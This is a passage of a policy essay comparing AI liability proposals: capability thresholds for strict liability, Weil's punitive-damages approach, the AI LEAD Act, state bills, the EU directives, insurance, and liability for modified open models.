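Strong generality means a wide range of application, including tasks the developer did not train the system for. The definition's examples include GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games. MuZero is an odd choice because DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so the version that mastered Go could not play chess. If an example in the definition is this debatable, companies will dispute harder cases. A legislature could instead count the fields in which a system reaches a pass mark, such as six out of ten. The list of fields would be somewhat arbitrary, but a developer could check its system against it.

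Strong intelligence means matching human experts, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. This is the easiest property to measure because many benchmarks compare AI with professionals, but the result depends on which tasks are tested. For example, the best models have scored far higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. Another problem is that the safe harbour for weak systems depends on the tasks the developer intends the system to do, so a developer could list the tasks its system does badly and leave out the ones it does well.

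Requiring all three properties has the same drawbacks as requiring a minimum score in every ability. Measurement errors add up, and a developer can avoid strict liability by having its system fail a single test. An expert hacking agent that can do nothing else would also avoid strict liability, because it is narrow. Aguirre suggests tighter regulation for some narrow systems, such as one with expertise in virology, but his liability rule makes no exception for them.

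### Weil's proposals: liability for the risk created

In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that the law should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A capability score would be evidence of the risk, but no particular score would decide the case. The result could depend on whether a court describes the activity as using a chatbot, which is common, or as training a frontier model, which is not.

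Weil doubts that negligence liability is enough, because courts usually ask whether the defendant omitted a particular precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on the public. In a negligence case, courts would rarely consider whether the developer should have built the system at all.

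Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Weil would make developers pay for that risk through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion one. The larger accident has an expected cost of $10 million a year. To charge the developer for it through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages ($10 million / 0.01) to each award of $100 million.

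This is elegant in theory but hard to apply. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is ten times the compensation. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million probability with much confidence, and if the true probability were one in 100,000, the punitive award would have to be $10 billion.

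Unlike Aguirre's rule, Weil's approach would cover the narrow hacking agent, and it sets no threshold for developers to stay just below. Its main disadvantage is uncertainty, because a developer might learn only after years of litigation that its work was abnormally dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, has since drafted a state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that also avoids using his three properties. The act imposes strict liability when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Liability applies only if the developer has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. The model must also work in at least two cognitive domains, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing harm on that scale.

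Almost any chatbot meets the two-domain condition, and a model that has caused a catastrophe was clearly capable of causing one. After an accident, the parties would therefore argue about causation and the size of the harm, not about test scores. A threshold on harm also has a sharp cutoff, since $990 million in property damage would not qualify, but a developer can't aim for an accident of a particular size as it can aim for a score. The bill still needs to define "high-capability AI model", the term used in its provision on open models.

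### The case for ordinary fault

Fault-based liability rewards care because a developer who takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing. Under strict liability, the same developer still pays for accidents it could not have prevented at reasonable cost, so it may withhold a useful product, such as a cheap medical model whose benefits go mostly to patients. Fault-based liability also lets a court hold the user responsible when the user caused the problem. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says it remains unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

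The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Strict liability would make them liable in this way, but negligence would do so only partly, because a careful creator is not liable under it.

The main weakness of fault-based liability is that victims have trouble proving fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that they cannot show negligence or a defect when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety. The law may also have gaps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its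 own. In the same article, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law.

These are good reasons to change the rules of evidence and fill the gaps, but they do not by themselves justify strict liability. The better argument for strict liability is that some risk remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and victims bear that risk under a negligence rule.

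### US bills without a general-capability line

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability law for AI. It would cover any software that makes or facilitates predictions, recommendations or decisions, regardless of its capability. The bill offers four routes to liability: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). The last is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took "all possible care", but the victim still has to show a defect.

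Capability matters under the bill only because it affects what counts as safe. The definition of "design" includes unexpected skills that appear in the system, so a developer can't argue that a dangerous skill was never part of the design. To prove defective design, the victim normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Even without the statute, a court has allowed a product-liability claim over a chatbot to proceed in a case against Character.AI, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

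Other proposals vary mainly in how much fault they require. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and their bill reportedly includes criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

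The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced, would do the opposite. It would protect frontier developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under a rule like this, a company above the frontier threshold could face less liability than an ordinary software firm, so it might prefer to be above the threshold.

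### The EU's two directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and has no general-capability threshold. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume any defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, including injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of an attack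 by AI agents.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some claims that fall outside product liability, but it still required fault. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

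### A cliff worth $15 million a year

Suppose a legislature makes developers strictly liable above a capability threshold and liable only for negligence below it. If a system has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 billion in harm, its developer's expected liability above the threshold is 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year. Below the threshold, it is $5 million a year if claimants win only a quarter of negligence cases. The developer would therefore pay up to $15 million a year to keep the system below the threshold, even if the system remained just as dangerous.

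The developer might spend part of that money on real safety, such as removing a dangerous ability, but could also spend it on lowering the official score. A developer below the line also has less reason to invest in safety. The $8 million monitoring system that halves the risk saves a strictly liable developer $10 million a year. Below the line, it saves only $2.5 million unless it also helps the developer win in court, so the developer would probably not buy it.

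The jump in liability at the threshold matters most to developers near it who have little to gain from extra capability. If staying below the threshold means selling a weaker model that earns $40 million less, a developer will accept strict liability as long as it expects that to cost less than $40 million. Aguirre's hope that liability will stop companies from building AGI therefore depends on expected damages being very large and on companies being able to pay them.

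A legislature can make the cliff smaller in three ways.

Under graduated liability, the victim could recover a share of the damages without proving fault, with the share rising from zero at a score of 50 to 100 per cent at 70. The victim would have to prove negligence to recover the rest. If the share is f, the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars is 20f + 5(1 − f), or 5 + 15f. Each point on the test adds $0.75 million, so a four-point measurement error changes the expected cost by $3 million instead of possibly $15 million. The drawback is that two people with identical injuries would recover different amounts because the systems that injured them scored 55 and 65.

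**Shifting the burden of proof** would require a developer above the threshold to prove that it took reasonable care. If claimants then won 60 per cent of cases instead of 25, the expected liability would be $12 million and the cliff would shrink to $7 million. A careful developer with good records would still pay nothing. The shift would also address the problem that the developer holds the evidence.

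**Compulsory insurance.** A company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer has $200 million in assets, even strict liability costs it only $4 million a year (2 per cent of $200 million), and the victims bear most of the risk. Compulsory cover of $1 billion would cost at least $20 million a year under strict liability. An insurer that could verify the monitoring would charge about $10 million less, which would give the developer a reason to install it.

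But an insurance requirement that starts at the threshold makes the jump in cost larger for a small company. Below the threshold, the developer with $200 million in assets has an expected liability of $1 million a year, because claimants win a quarter of cases and can collect at most $200 million. Its yearly cost would rise by $19 million at the threshold, so required cover should start low and increase gradually with capability. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because they have little data on past AI accidents and a flaw in one model could harm thousands of customers at once. The US has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy about $500 million of private cover per site and share the cost of larger accidents.

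ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, calls for more research on combining approaches. A sensible combination would use the capability threshold only to shift the burden of proof, and reserve strict liability for catastrophic harm, whatever the system's score. An error in the test would then affect who bears the burden of proof, but would not by itself decide who pays damages.

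### Which version, and which test?

A company may have changed its model several times between an accident and the trial, or withdrawn it altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. The version involved in the accident is the one that matters, so developers should have to keep a copy of each released version, with its instructions, tools, settings and test records. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Keeping software and chips that can still run it may be harder, and the law has to set a retention period. The AI LEAD Act would let a victim sue up to four years after discovering the harm and its cause, so no fixed period would cover every case.

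The right test set-up depends on what the court needs to know. The tester should use the strongest available set-up to establish whether the model was above the threshold. Experts investigating what caused the accident need to reproduce the customer's set-up at the time, which may have been much weaker.

A later test may also contradict the official one. Suppose a model scores 45 in January, below the threshold of 50, and causes an accident in June. In December, researchers find a better way to prompt the same version, and it scores 62. The victim will argue that the model was above the threshold all along, and the developer will argue that nobody could have known.

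Under the AI LEAD Act, a claim for failure to warn depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen from the scientific knowledge of the time. The EU directive similarly gives the manufacturer a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence.

The January result should settle which liability rule applies, unless the developer withheld information or weakened the model for the test. If a later result could change the rule, no developer or insurer could rely on a pass, and the threshold would lose its main advantage. But the court should still admit the December result as evidence of what the model could do, since the victim may need it to prove causation or a defect. Legislators should be similarly cautious about applying new liability rules retroactively. One bill would cover lawsuits filed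 after it becomes law even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

### Developers who test voluntarily

A developer has less reason to look for dangerous abilities if the results can be used against it. If a voluntary test has a 30 per cent chance of moving a system over the threshold, and crossing it costs the developer $15 million a year, running the test has an expected cost of $4.5 million a year, plus the cost of the test itself. US evidence rules generally prevent a victim from using repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Those rules do not protect tests the company ran before the accident.

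Voluntary test results should not move a system over the threshold by themselves, but they should oblige the developer to report them and submit the system to an official test. Victims should also be able to use them in court to show what the developer knew. If all internal tests were excluded, a company that knew its system could sabotage a power grid could hide the best evidence of its carelessness. The law should also give no advantage to a developer who chose not to test. The AI LEAD Act helps because it counts testing and auditing as part of a product's design, so a victim could argue that too little testing was itself a failure of reasonable care.

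### Models that others have modified

Suppose a developer releases a model that anyone can download, and it scores 45 on a test with a pass mark of 50. A small company with $100,000 in assets removes the model's safeguards and trains it further, which raises its score to 56. The modified model then causes $1 billion in harm.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the small company would be liable as a developer if its change was a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that changed the product's purpose, function or design. The original developer would escape strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. Under the EU directive, too, a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. If only the small company is liable, the victims will recover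 at most $100,000.

Under the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, a frontier developer that releases a model's parameters would be liable, for five years after the release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version derived from them. The small company would be liable under the bill only if it had also carried out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, though victims could still sue it under other laws. The bill gives victims a richer defendant, but it gives the company that removed the safeguards little reason to be careful. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would instead allow joint and several liability across the whole AI value chain.

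Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deploys a model may also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An American company that used an open model from a foreign developer could therefore be liable for a defect it did not create and had no practical way to find.

The capability test could help to divide responsibility between a model's original developer and companies that later modify it. If the official tester may train a model before scoring it, the score reflects abilities that others can add with modest effort. The original developer should be responsible for those abilities because it could have foreseen them. A company that adds abilities beyond that level should be responsible for what it adds and should have the modified model tested. In the example, if the tester could have raised the score from 45 to 56 with a week of training,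 the original model should have counted as above the threshold.
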